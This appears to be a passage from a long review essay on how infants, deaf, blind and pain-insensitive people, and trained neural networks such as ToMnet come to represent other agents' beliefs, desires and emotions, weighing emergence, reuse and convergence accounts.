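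The infants all watched the same film, so the actor's behaviour cannot explain the difference. They may have attributed a false belief to her, or they may only have expected her to search where she last saw the toy. Senju and colleagues did not claim to know which. Their result is also less secure than the gaze-following results, because they adapted the film from a 2007 study of two-year-olds that other laboratories later failed to replicate.

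Adults do not seem to make this kind of inference automatically. In *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, adults showed no sign of being influenced by a blindfolded agent's belief when they had to infer that belief from their own experience of the blindfold. The task may have been too demanding for the influence to arise without effort. The result doesn't show that adults can't make the inference when they try.

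Meltzoff and Brooks offer three possibilities for what the infants transferred from themselves to the adult. The infants may have supposed that the adult's view went dark as theirs had, learned that people can't see through the cloth, or learned a rule about positions, that nobody can see an object when the cloth is between them and it. Meltzoff and Brooks think the last account has special merit. The rule applies to the self and to others in the same way, so infants don't need to start from a concept of their own seeing.

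The blindfold studies therefore show that infants use their own experience as evidence about others, as the reuse claim requires. They don't show that this experience is better than other evidence. Testing that would require another group of infants, who learned about the cloth by watching someone else behind it fail to find a toy. If this group did as well, a theory theorist could say that infants had learned a fact about cloths and that how they learned it made no difference.

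### Mirrors and helping

Doris Bischof-Köhler found that toddlers who recognise themselves in a mirror are also more likely to help a person in distress. In the usual mirror test, someone secretly marks the child's face, and the child passes if they touch the mark on their own face when they see it in the mirror.

*The emergence of human prosociality* explains why the two might go together. A child who catches another person's distress but doesn't realise whose it is will treat it as their own and may try to get away from it. To help, the child has to connect the feeling with the other person's situation. For the shared concept of frustration discussed earlier, mirror recognition would be a sign that the child can tell whose frustration it is, but little evidence of where the concept came from.

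Both abilities also improve with age, which can produce a correlation between them even if they are unrelated. Suppose a researcher tests 50 toddlers aged 16 months, of whom 20% pass the mirror test and 20% help, and 50 aged 22 months, of whom 80% pass and 80% help, and that passing is unrelated to helping within each age group. Across all 100 children, 68% of those who pass will help, compared with 32% of those who fail. Comparing children of the same age removes this effect, but some children are ahead of others their age in language, memory or attention, any of which might make both tasks easier.

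Later findings fit a link between self-recognition and helping better than one between self-recognition and concern. According to *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, toddlers' helping is related to self-recognition. Their empathic concern, such as looking worried for someone who is hurt, is related to it only when mothers report on self-recognition in a questionnaire, not when researchers test the children directly. Helping also requires a child to work out what to do and then do it, so differences in general maturity could affect helping more than concern.

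Some concern for others appears long before children pass the mirror test. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites evidence of it at three months. It also cites experiments in which infants distinguished recordings of their own crying from another infant's. They might do this just because one cry sounds familiar. But if they have some sense of which distress is theirs, the mirror test measures a later and more demanding form of self-knowledge, and a child who fails it may still have a self-model.

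### Starting from other people's view

Victoria Southgate proposed in 2020 that very young infants are "altercentric" rather than egocentric, meaning that they remember best what other people are attending to. This bias could help them learn, because infants who can hardly move around depend on others to pick out what is worth noticing. She suggests that the bias is possible because infants do not yet have a distinct representation of themselves, and that once they develop one, their own view begins to compete with other people's.

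Her proposal would explain why infants sometimes seem to pass false-belief tests that three-year-olds fail. An infant who remembers the toy where the other person last saw it will expect that person to search there, without thinking about what that person believes. An older child remembers where the toy really is and has to set this knowledge aside. On this account, passing these tests would not show that infants have a concept of belief.

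In *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023) tested whether infants make this memory error. Eight-month-olds watched an animation in which a conveyor belt carried a ball behind one screen and then behind another. A woman watched the first move, but curtains closed in front of her before the second, so only the infant saw the ball reach its final place. One screen then came down, and there was nothing behind it.

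When no woman appeared, infants' first looks lasted about 25% longer if the ball was missing from its final place than if the first place was empty, as expected if they remembered where it had gone. This effect was only just distinguishable from zero. When the woman had seen the first move, the pattern reversed, and infants looked about 39% longer when the ball was missing from the place where she had seen it. This estimate combines 32 infants with 32 more from an exact repetition of the experiment. Infants who saw the woman watched the second move as closely as those who didn't, so her disappearance doesn't seem to have distracted them from it.

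Other results fit the proposal less well. If infants remember best what they see together with someone else, they should firmly remember the ball's final place when the woman watches it arrive there. But they showed no clear expectation in any of the three versions where she watched it arrive. Manea and colleagues then found, in an analysis they chose only after seeing the results, that infants who divided their attention between the woman and the ball did remember the final place. If the woman simply disrupted the infants' memory, that would explain why they had no clear expectation in those versions, but not why they expected the ball in the wrong place when she saw only the first move.

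At 12 months, the error no longer appeared. As a group, the 48 infants in the critical version expected the ball in neither place, perhaps because they were in transition or because some still made the error and others didn't. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* adds pupil-size evidence of the error at nine months and of correct memory by 18 months.

Two methods therefore provide evidence of the error, but its connection with the self-model rests mostly on timing. Infants' memory and mobility also change a great deal between eight and 18 months. Children in different cultures begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at different ages, so researchers could test whether the error disappears later where self-recognition comes later.

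Yeung and colleagues (2022) measured self-recognition directly by giving 18-month-olds the mirror test. They also measured the infants' pupils, which widen under mental effort, while the infants anticipated the action of someone whose view of events differed from their own. Infants who recognised themselves showed more sign of conflict, specifically in the condition designed to make the two views clash most, as Southgate's proposal predicts. But this is another correlation at an age when much else is developing, so it has the same weakness as the link between passing the mirror test and helping.

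### Whether the two lines conflict

The training studies suggest that infants learn about others from their own experience, while Southgate suggests that infants give priority to other people's view before they have much sense of self. These ideas are compatible if infants can learn from an experience without representing it as theirs. A three-month-old in sticky mittens may learn that a hand that reaches for a toy gets it. The infant can learn this without thinking of the hand as its own, in which case what it learned applies immediately to the actor's hand.

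The infants' ages fit this. The mittens had their effect at three months and the opaque cloth at 12 months, whereas children typically start to pass the mirror test at around 18 months. So the infants used their own experience before they showed clear signs of the kind of self-model that the test measures.

Another finding suggests that infants need a concept themselves before they can use it to understand someone else, even at an age when other people's views still sway them. Kampis and Kovács (2022), in *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, tested 14-month-olds on objects with two identities. Infants who understood that one object could have both identities were influenced by another person's belief about the object, and kept searching a box in line with that belief. Infants who did not understand this showed no sign of attributing a belief about the object to the other person. Here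 too, the first group may simply have been more advanced in general.

However, this way of reconciling the two lines weakens the reuse claim. If early experiences have no owner, the infant forms a single concept that was never about anyone in particular, and much of the data for it comes from the infant's own experience. The infant still avoids storing everything twice, but it doesn't first build a concept of itself and then apply it to others.

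The two ideas predict different results when an infant's own experience contradicts what someone else has seen. If infants understand others by projecting their own view, that view should override the other person's from the start. Southgate expects the other person's view to override the infant's in the first year, and the infant's own view to interfere later. The results at eight months favour Southgate for the location of a hidden ball. Infants' understanding of wants may develop differently. The 14-month-olds in the broccoli test seemed to project their own taste, but very few of them responded, and they were past the age at which the memory error disappears.

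### From seeing and reaching to wanting and feeling

Nearly all of these experiments concern seeing and reaching, and their results may not extend to values and emotions. A cloth blocks everyone's view in the same way, so an infant who has looked through it can predict what an adult will see. But people differ in whether they like broccoli, and an infant who relies on its own tastes to predict theirs would make the mistake that a concept of other people's values has to correct. Infants could still learn from their own experience what wanting is like, and then learn from others what each person wants, but the mitten and blindfold experiments don't test this.

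Emotions are a more promising case, because people tend to react alike to pain or a bitter taste. The research on mirrors and helping is the only work here that deals directly with distress, and it is correlational. An experiment closer to the trick blindfold one would use the bitter tea described earlier, with some toddlers tasting it and others only watching someone drink it. If the toddlers who tasted it expected the next drinker to be disappointed, and not just to pull a face, they would be connecting the taste with what that person had hoped for.

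## People who grow up without sight, early language or pain

Some people grow up without sight, early language or pain. Psychologists can compare what they understand about other people with what everyone else understands, since it would be unethical to raise children this way as an experiment. Some of them have missed part of the evidence about other people, and others have missed experiences of their own.

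| History | What is missing | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with late access to a sign language | Conversation about what people want, feel and believe | Emergence |
| Blind from birth | The sight of faces and movements, and the experience of seeing | Convergence, and reuse when the question is what someone sees |
| Insensitive to pain from birth | One's own pain | Reuse |
| Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions | A clear grasp of one's own feelings | Reuse |

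### Deaf children in hearing families

More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom know little or no sign language. Peterson and Siegal, in *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*, cite a study in which 81% of hearing mothers said they could communicate with their deaf preschooler only about things that were present. Such a child sees what people do but learns little about why. Many of these children first encounter a sign language at school, at age five or six.

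In 1995, Peterson and Siegal gave a false-belief task to 26 Australian children with this background, aged eight to 13. Only 35% passed, although most hearing children pass by four or five. In a second study, 46% of signers from hearing homes passed, compared with 89% of native signers, who had grown up with a fluent signer in the family. Deafness itself therefore doesn't cause the delay. Brain damage is also an unlikely cause, because children deafened after birth by damage to the ear alone did no better than those who might have suffered brain damage before birth.

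Deaf children who had learned to sign late did better on the false-photograph task, which is very similar to the false-belief task but doesn't involve a mind. Someone photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports that 34 of 35 deaf young people in Peru passed the photograph task, however much language they had experienced. So these children have trouble understanding that a belief can be out of date, even though they understand that a picture can be.

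Deaf people who learn sign language late might fail false-belief tasks because the questions are hard to follow. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal used "thought pictures" to reduce the language in the test, in two studies with 100 and 39 participants. Late signers still did worse than native signers, even after accounting for their grasp of syntax. But *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023) questions whether failing false-belief tasks shows a deficit in theory of mind.

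### A new language in Nicaragua

Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a sign language in the late 1970s, when a school in Managua brought many of them together for the first time. The first group had no existing language to learn. Children who arrived later learned a richer version from them.

In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested eight signers from the first group and ten from the second in 2001, then tested again two years later. According to Scientific American, the task told a story like Maxi's in pictures and needed very few words. Participants chose how the story ended, with a picture of a boy looking for his toy either where he had left it or where it was now.

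The adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and did not show that they understood false belief. They were older than the second group and had watched people for longer, but this experience had not made up for the lack of language. Over the two years, the signers whose language developed also improved on the task. This is better evidence than a single comparison between groups, because the same people changed. Something else may have changed too, such as how much time they spent with other signers.

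*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) describes a study of four deaf Nicaraguans, aged 26 to 35, who had never learned a conventional language. They communicated with hearing relatives through gestures of their own, called homesign, and had fairly ordinary social lives. All four could tell what a person across a table saw.

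In the main test, participants matched a matchbox with something to light, such as a candle, then opened it and found a key. Next, they predicted what a newcomer would match the box with, and earned a small payment if they were right. All four homesigners clearly remembered the key, but they expected the newcomer to choose a lock, as if the newcomer also knew about the key. They had just made the newcomer's mistake themselves, but this experience did not help them predict it. They also failed a similar test with fake cookies.

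The comparison groups also struggled. Of six signers from the first Nicaraguan group, three passed the cookie test and one passed the matchbox test. Of eight hearing adults with little or no schooling, four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. If the four homesigners had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie test as those hearing adults, all four would fail about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The same calculation for the matchbox test gives about 15%. The result fits the other evidence on language but would be weak evidence on its own.

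### Why beliefs might need conversation

Learning by prediction could produce this pattern. An observer who assumes everyone knows where things are will usually predict correctly, because people mostly search in the right place. In the earlier example, a goal variable became worth adding after 20,000 situations because the shortcut failed in one out of 100. If people search in the wrong place only once in 1,000 searches, the same calculation implies that a belief variable becomes worth adding after 200,000 searches. A variable for what people want helps predict nearly every action, so it should become worth adding much sooner.

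Conversation supplies evidence about beliefs far more often. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, point out that even a question like "Where are my keys?" provides evidence about beliefs, desires and how these lead to behaviour. On this explanation, homesigners can learn by prediction as well as anyone else, but the evidence they get makes a concept of belief less useful for predicting people.

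But conversation also teaches. A parent who says "she thinks it's in the drawer" comes close to labelling a mental state. The studies of deaf people can't separate these two roles. Richardson and colleagues leave open whether vocabulary, grammar or conversation itself matters most.

### Whether wants and feelings suffer too

If representing what people want improves prediction sooner than representing what they believe, late access to language should delay children's understanding of desires less than their understanding of beliefs. The limited evidence on desires fits this prediction. In a study included in Peterson and Siegal's review, Steeds, Rowe and Dowker (1997) tested 22 profoundly deaf children in England. About 70% succeeded on false belief, and all of them succeeded on questions about desires. Gagne and Coppola's participants also predicted which sticker another person would prefer,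 but these trials were mainly practice, and participants could guess correctly by chance.

There is less evidence on emotions. Richardson and colleagues tested 33 children aged four to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language, including 12 who had started learning it up to seven years late. When the stories and questions were in sign language, the late signers answered 75% correctly and the native signers 83%, and children with longer delays did worse at a given age. The researchers grouped questions about desires and emotions with questions about true beliefs, and the effect of the delay did not clearly differ between these questions and the harder ones. With so few late signers, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

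Late-signing children did almost as well as native signers on the signed false-belief questions, answering 80% correctly compared with 82%. The gap was much wider on moral judgements, at 70% and 91%. In a mostly pictorial version of the test, which left out the most advanced questions, learning to sign late had no clear effect on the overall score. After a few years of fluent signing, children may catch up on false belief but still lag behind on subtler matters.

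Richardson and colleagues also scanned some of the children while they watched signed stories. Some stories described what a character believed, wanted or felt, others described people's appearance or relationships, and others described physical events. The researchers focused on the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear that becomes more specialised for thinking about mental states as children grow.

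In 15 native signers, the region's response to stories about appearance and relationships was on average about 45% of the way from its response to physical events to its response to mental states. In eight late signers, it was about 75% of the way, so the region distinguished less sharply between people's minds and other facts about them. Younger hearing children show a similar pattern. The difference between native and late signers did not appear in adults or when participants watched a film without language, and children with a more specialised region did not do better on the tests. Late language seems to delay the specialisation, but the mental-state stories mixed beliefs, desires and emotions, so the scans can't show whether the delay affects all three.

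### Growing up blind

Blind children can take part in family conversation from the start, but they can't see faces or gestures, or follow someone's eyes to find out what has caught their attention. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* notes that blindness also removes some first-person experience. A person born blind has never seen anything, yet has to understand what it means for Anna to see that the coffee tin is empty.

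Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of adults born blind. According to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, thinking about mental states engaged the same regions as in sighted adults, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides. This supports a limited form of convergence, in which learners with the same basic design but different data come to use the same brain regions for the same task. It doesn't show that their concepts match, since one region could represent frustration differently in different people.

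Studies have reached different conclusions about whether blind children learn to understand other people's minds later than sighted children. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave false-belief tasks to children aged seven to ten. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the 60 sighted children, and the 33 who were legally blind but had some sight scored in between. But *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no delay when it used suitable verbal tasks.

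The second study included many older children, so it may have missed an early delay that they had since outgrown. The cause of blindness may also matter. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use* cites research in which children whose blindness came from the eyes alone did as well as sighted children, and only those with a neurological cause showed delays.

Language probably helps blind children catch up. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the gap between totally blind and sighted children depended on the children's verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities* also suggests that blind children compensate through language, but does not test this.

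Sighted children of blind parents have a milder version of the same problem, because they learn less about attention from their parents' eyes. Wysocka, Haman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*, found that these children did not differ from the children of sighted parents in attributing beliefs. Gaze is useful evidence about minds, but children seem able to learn to attribute beliefs with less of it from their parents.

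### One code for a face and a voice

Emotions allow a more direct test of whether different senses lead to the same concept. A sighted person can learn about anger from faces and voices, while a blind person has to rely on voices, touch and what people say. If both ended up with the same concept, it would have to capture what angry faces and angry voices have in common, such as the insults that cause anger and the quarrels that follow, rather than the look of a frown.

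Neuroscientists call a brain representation supramodal if it carries the same information whichever sense supplied it. To look for one, researchers can train a classifier to distinguish anger from fear using people's brain activity as they look at faces, then test whether it still works when the same people listen to voices. For the convergence claim, it is most useful to train and test the classifier on people with different histories, for example by training it on sighted people looking at faces and testing it on blind people listening to voices. Success would show that both groups use the same region and organise emotions in a similar way within it.

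A supramodal code for anger would also suggest the redundancy that a natural latent requires, in which either a face or a voice alone is enough evidence of anger.

*Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* cites earlier studies that reported supramodal codes for emotion, which are shared across kinds of expression. Participants in those studies had to identify the emotion. In the paper's own experiment, participants did a task unrelated to emotion, and the activity found was specific to the kind of expression. People may therefore form the shared code only when they need it. Participants who have to identify an emotion may also silently name it, in which case a classifier applied to their brain activity could be detecting a word such as "angry".

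### Judging pain without having felt it

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Simulation theory predicts that they will find other people's pain hard to judge. Under theory theory, they could learn to judge it as well as anyone else by watching and listening.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that patients born unable to feel pain judged other people's pain much as healthy participants did in two of three tests. The two groups gave similar pain ratings for imaginary accidents they read or heard about, and they recognised pain in faces about equally well. But when they watched film clips of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, the patients rated the pain lower, disagreed more with one another and felt less distress than the healthy participants did.

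The patients could have learned the first two skills from other people. People talk about how much a burn or a broken bone hurts, and even someone who has never felt pain can see a grimace. The silent clips required the patients to judge the pain from the injury alone. People who feel pain can do this by remembering how their own injuries felt, but the patients had little to base a judgment on. Feeling pain seems to teach people more about how much a given injury hurts than about what pain is.

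A theory theorist could accept this. Someone who has never felt pain has fewer examples to learn from and perhaps less reason to notice them, so their theory could be less accurate even if nobody simulates anything. The results fit this explanation as well as they fit reuse.

The patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings of pain, but the healthy participants showed no such link. The patients may have had to imagine the injured person's situation deliberately, which some people do more readily than others.

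Brain scans supported simulation theory less than Danziger expected. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 healthy people watched injuries and pained faces. Both groups showed activity in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, regions that also respond to one's own pain. Many researchers had taken this activity as a sign that observers simulate the pain they see. The patients had no experience of pain to reuse, so the activity must have some other source, such as the unpleasantness of the scene.

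Radiology Business' *The 'pain matrix' may only be peripherally related to pain* describes a small experiment in which Tim Salomons and colleagues applied a painful stimulus to participants' hands. Four healthy people rated the pain 3.2 out of 10 on average. Two people who cannot feel pain reported none, but the brain regions usually associated with pain responded normally. Because these regions can be active without pain, their activity is poor evidence that an observer shares someone else's pain.

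This weakens one argument for simulation but doesn't refute simulation. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger says that other regions, such as the amygdala, might still mirror pain, but his team couldn't measure activity there. He also suggests that the patients may relate physical pain to emotional pain they have felt, such as grief or rejection. They could then be reusing a more general concept of suffering. To rule that out, researchers would need to study someone who had never felt bad in any way.

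### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

People with alexithymia have feelings but struggle to identify them. They contrast with the pain patients, who have a concept of pain without the experience. If people use one concept of frustration for themselves and others, those who have trouble recognising their own frustration should also have trouble recognising Anna's.

Some findings support this. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* describes a study in which people with high alexithymia attributed less pain to faces. *Neuroimaging studies of alexithymia* reports that people with alexithymia were also worse at interpreting the mental states of animated triangles that moved like people.

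A better-known study by Bird and colleagues (2010) measured responses to another person's pain. As *The alexithymic brain* describes it, participants saw a coloured arrow indicating that their partner was about to feel pain. Those with more alexithymia showed less activity in the anterior insula, whether or not they were autistic. Bird and colleagues attributed the weaker response to alexithymia rather than autism. However, participants already knew from the arrow what their partner would feel, so the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise it. Insula activity is also an uncertain sign of a shared feeling, given the work on people born without pain.

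Later findings conflict on how much alexithymia explains. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* cites a study in which alexithymia helped explain differences between autistic and non-autistic people in emotional empathy, but not in understanding others' perspectives. In another study it cites, an autism diagnosis predicted both emotional empathy and perspective-taking better than alexithymia did.

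These results are all correlations, so they don't show whether people first apply the concept to themselves or to others. Carruthers thinks that people know their own minds by interpreting themselves, so he could also expect trouble recognizing one's own emotions to go with trouble recognizing other people's. On his view, someone who had learned a poor concept of frustration from other people would misread their own frustration too.

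According to *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch*, psychopaths are at least as good as most people at working out what others think and feel, but lack the usual emotional reaction and sympathy. We would expect this if prediction produces the concept that other people have values and emotions, while something else makes people care. A weak response to suffering is therefore not evidence that someone lacks the concept.

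### The brain that all of them share

When participants in these studies succeed despite missing data, the remaining data may have been enough to learn the concept, or the human brain may have supplied part of it. *Are Supramodality and Cross-Modal Plasticity the Yin and Yang of Brain Development?* reviews evidence that much of the brain's organisation develops independently of visual experience. If genes help determine where people process mental states, blind and sighted people could use the same regions without having converged on them through learning.

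Many deaf children with little early language fail false-belief tasks years after other children pass them, so neither inherited structure nor watching people is enough for children to understand false beliefs at the usual age. There is no comparable failure in understanding desires. Desires may be easy to learn by prediction, or inherited structure may cover them better than it covers beliefs.

Blind people and people without pain could still learn from what others told them. Homesigners missed those conversations, but they could see people's faces and had wants and pains of their own. None of the groups lacked both language and the relevant experience, so we can't tell from these studies whether someone who could learn only from other people's behaviour would come to understand what those people feel.

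## Networks trained from scratch to predict agents

A small network starts with random weights, so it inherits no knowledge of minds, and researchers choose everything it learns from. They can also decide whether it has goals and experiences of its own. This lets them study separately the influences that always occur together in a child.

A network's training determines what its success can show. A network trained only to predict what it will observe is a direct test of whether prediction produces the concept that others have values and emotions. A supervised network is also given answers that its observations don't contain, such as what an agent believes or ought to do. A network trained by reward learns whatever increases its reward, and it may model other agents only because its reward depends on them. Both of these last two kinds of network can still show whether a learner benefits from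 reusing its own concepts.

### A variable for what an agent prefers

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network called ToMnet that predicts the behaviour of simple agents moving around an 11 × 11 grid. It receives records of what an agent did in earlier mazes and predicts the same agent's next step in a new maze, the object the agent will end up taking and the squares it will pass through. In the main experiments, training was self-supervised, because the network learned to predict only behaviour and was not given the agent's goal or identity.

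ToMnet has three parts:

- The character net turns each earlier episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum is the character embedding, which describes what stays the same about the agent.
- The mental state net combines this embedding with what the agent has done so far in the current maze.
- The prediction net uses both results and the current layout to make the forecasts.

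Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce errors in the forecasts.

The first agents had no goals. Each one chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single action, while in another the agents mixed their actions more evenly. After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer would predict another step left with 96% probability in the first population and 25% in the second. Networks trained on each population came close to the ideal forecasts. They had learned how much one action reveals about an agent, which depends on how agents in that population usually behave.

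The next agents had preferences among the four objects in each maze, and nearly all of them valued one object far more than the others. They planned their routes perfectly, with a small penalty for each step. When Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted the character embedding to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, the plot showed which object each agent preferred, even when the network had learned to predict only the agent's next step.

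The network also learned when a choice is weak evidence of a preference. In one experiment, moving was so costly for 20% of the agents that they generally took whatever was nearest. Suppose they always did so, and that an ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest object a quarter of the time. An agent that walks past other objects to reach a distant one must then be ordinary. But if it takes the nearest object, the probability that it is one of the 20% is

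0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%.

In a new maze, the agent would choose the same object only about 63% of the time. ToMnet drew this distinction after a single episode, predicting the same choice with high confidence after a detour and with less confidence after a short trip. Inverse planning makes the same kind of prediction, but its designers have to supply the planner, whereas ToMnet had to learn how agents plan.

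ToMnet has no goals of its own through which to understand the agents, so this is emergence without reuse, at least for a simple preference. However, the researchers gave it more help than the kitchen camera gets. They sorted the episodes by agent, so ToMnet never had to recognize that it was watching the same individual again. They also gave it a separate part for an agent's lasting traits, so it had to learn what to store there but not that individuals have such traits.

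### Prediction and compression

Agents' preferences were harder to find inside ToMnet when the agents were more complicated. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 120 neural networks to act as agents, trained ToMnet on their behaviour, and then tested it on 120 new agents. Some agents were blind, some saw only the squares around them and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Each had one of four favourite objects.

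An embedding of two numbers was now too small for ToMnet to learn well. It predicted better with eight numbers, but the researchers could see little order in them. When they added a penalty for the amount of information in the embedding, two of the eight numbers came to represent the agent's type, two represented its favourite object, and the other four carried no information.

The penalty contains no labels, so this version is still self-supervised. Predicting an agent well requires information about its preferences, but the network may mix this with everything else it stores about the agent. The separate variable appeared when the penalty also pushed the network to store as little as possible, which fits Wentworth and Lorell's intuition about narrow channels.

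The compressed embedding also showed that the agents with sight but no memory fell into two groups, which the researchers hadn't known. One group explored by following walls on the right, and the other followed walls on the left. When the researchers set the embedding to the centre of either group, the predicted routes changed accordingly, so the embedding affected the predictions, as the steering test requires.

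ToMnet's embeddings of blind agents did not encode which object each agent preferred. The agents had been trained to prefer one, but they couldn't see where it was, so the preference had no visible effect on where they went. ToMnet represents a preference only as far as it helps predict behaviour, so it would leave out any value that an agent never gets to act on.

### When the agent is mistaken

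Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the false-belief task. An agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before going to it. As the agent reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it noticed only nearby swaps.

ToMnet received the whole maze as input, but it correctly predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and mostly carry on after a distant one. If it had treated everything in its input as visible to the agents, it would have predicted that they always react to a swap. It was less precise about where the agents' vision ended, and somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When the agents differed in how far they could see, it inferred each agent's range from its earlier behaviour.

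The network made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps. The researchers found this result the most surprising, but it also suggests a simpler explanation. Without swaps in training, the network can't have learned from examples of agents returning to the wrong place. It may have learned that an agent's next step depends mainly on nearby squares, which would be enough to make it discount a distant swap. In Butterfill's terms, ToMnet tracked what the agents could see, but it is less clear that it represented what they believed.

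In a further experiment, the researchers trained ToMnet to state the agents' beliefs. They first trained the agents to report their beliefs about where each object was, then used these reports as labels for ToMnet. ToMnet learned to predict the reports well, including the false ones. But this training was supervised, so it shows that beliefs can be recovered from behaviour once someone has specified what to look for.

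Chen and colleagues extended the approach in 2021 with a system that watched a robot through images instead of a grid and predicted its behaviour in new situations. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues describe this system in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024). They point out that most such work measures how well a system predicts intentions and neglects whether it learns an explicit representation of beliefs.

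### Learning about beliefs from one's own

An observer in the real world doesn't receive labels for other people's beliefs, but it may have access to its own beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised this possibility and warned that such data might be biased and noisy. Bianco and colleagues based their experiment on it. They suppose that a learner records its own actions and the beliefs behind them, trains a predictor on these records, and then applies the predictor to others.

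In one study, actors searched grid mazes for a target that they could see only from nearby. A planning program controlled each actor and tracked how likely the target was to be in each place. Two versions of an observer network were trained with supervised learning. Both saw up to five of the actor's recent steps and had to predict which of four identical-looking objects was the target, as well as the actor's next action and position. One version also learned to predict the actor's beliefs, with the planner's probabilities as labels, but the two were otherwise the same.

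The researchers trained the observers on between 5 and 300 mazes, with 30 searches in each, and tested them on 10 others. Learning about beliefs helped most when the actor's beliefs mattered most:

| Test condition | Training mazes | With beliefs | Without beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 25 | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| Target out of the actor's sight | 15 | 58.2% | 51.1% |
| Three other objects in line with the target, target in sight | 120 | 56.7% | 43.8% |
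| Three other objects in line with the target, target out of sight | 120 | 46.3% | 35.1% |

The largest gains the researchers highlighted came under these conditions. When all situations were counted, the gain was at most about 1.9 percentage points, partly because the target was often in view, and predicting the actor's belief then amounts to predicting the target. With only five mazes, there was no reliable gain.

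In both versions, the different outputs shared most of the network, so learning to predict beliefs also changed the part that predicts the target. Bianco and colleagues think this discouraged the network from memorising its examples. A network that has learned about beliefs is better prepared for someone who is still searching and may wander towards the wrong object.

The experiment doesn't test reuse, however. One version had belief labels and the other had none, so comparing them can't show whether a learner's own beliefs are especially useful. That would require a comparison with an equal number of labels for someone else's beliefs. The designers also fed records of "self" and "other" into the same network in the same form, so the reuse was built in, and the observer had no separate concepts of itself and others to merge.

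Some test actors planned less thoroughly than those in training, and others moved faster or slower. The observers' accuracy remained similar in most of these tests but fell for slow actors and for the poorest planners. The benefit of learning about beliefs tended to shrink as the actors planned less well. A predictor trained on one kind of agent can therefore work on somewhat different ones, but these actors differed in skill and speed, not in what they wanted.

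Bianco and colleagues also take their results as support for early theory of mind in infants. This goes too far, because the number of training mazes doesn't correspond to an infant's age. They also assume that the learner already has beliefs it can use as labels, which is the point in dispute.

### Using one's own choices to infer another's goal

A learner can also predict others by directly reusing its own decision-making, as simulation theory suggests. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Raileanu, Denton and colleagues used rewards to train agents to play games in which neither player can see the other's goal.

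An agent's network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess about the other player's goal, and chooses an action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, using the guess as that player's goal. It then adjusts the guess until the network would probably have chosen the action that player just took. The network's weights stay fixed during this step.

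In one game, two partners had 10 steps each to collect coins of three colours. Each partner was assigned a colour, and both received the same reward:

(coins of my colour)² + (coins of your colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

If the partners already have two coins of each colour, a third coin of an agent's own colour adds five points, while a third coin of the remaining colour subtracts five. An agent therefore benefits from working out its partner's colour early. Agents that inferred it with their own network collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the remaining colour. They still favoured their own colour, and did worse than agents that were told the partner's goal.

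Two comparison agents instead learned to predict the partner's next action, one with an extra output and the other with a separate network. They were right about half the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five actions. But they picked up as many useless coins as coins of their partner's colour.

This result is a reason for caution about the emergence claim, because it shows that a network can predict someone's actions fairly well without acquiring a representation of their goal that it can use. It doesn't refute the claim, because the networks were small and Raileanu and colleagues did not probe them for the partner's colour. The networks might have represented the colour without it affecting the agents' choices.

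The agents that used their own network also won 75–80% of games against the comparison agents when they competed for ingredients. They had less of an advantage in a game where one player had to hold a door open while the other walked through it. An agent could interpret both roles through its own choices only after learning to play both. Across the three games, the agents ended up with the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

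Here too, the designers built in the reuse by using the same weights for both players. The games suited this design because the players chose from the same list of goals and learned to pursue them in the same way. Raileanu and colleagues left cases where the other player differs from the learner to later work.

### Translating another's wants into one's own

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) deals with players that want different things. In the paper's example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a friend who is enjoying liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate.

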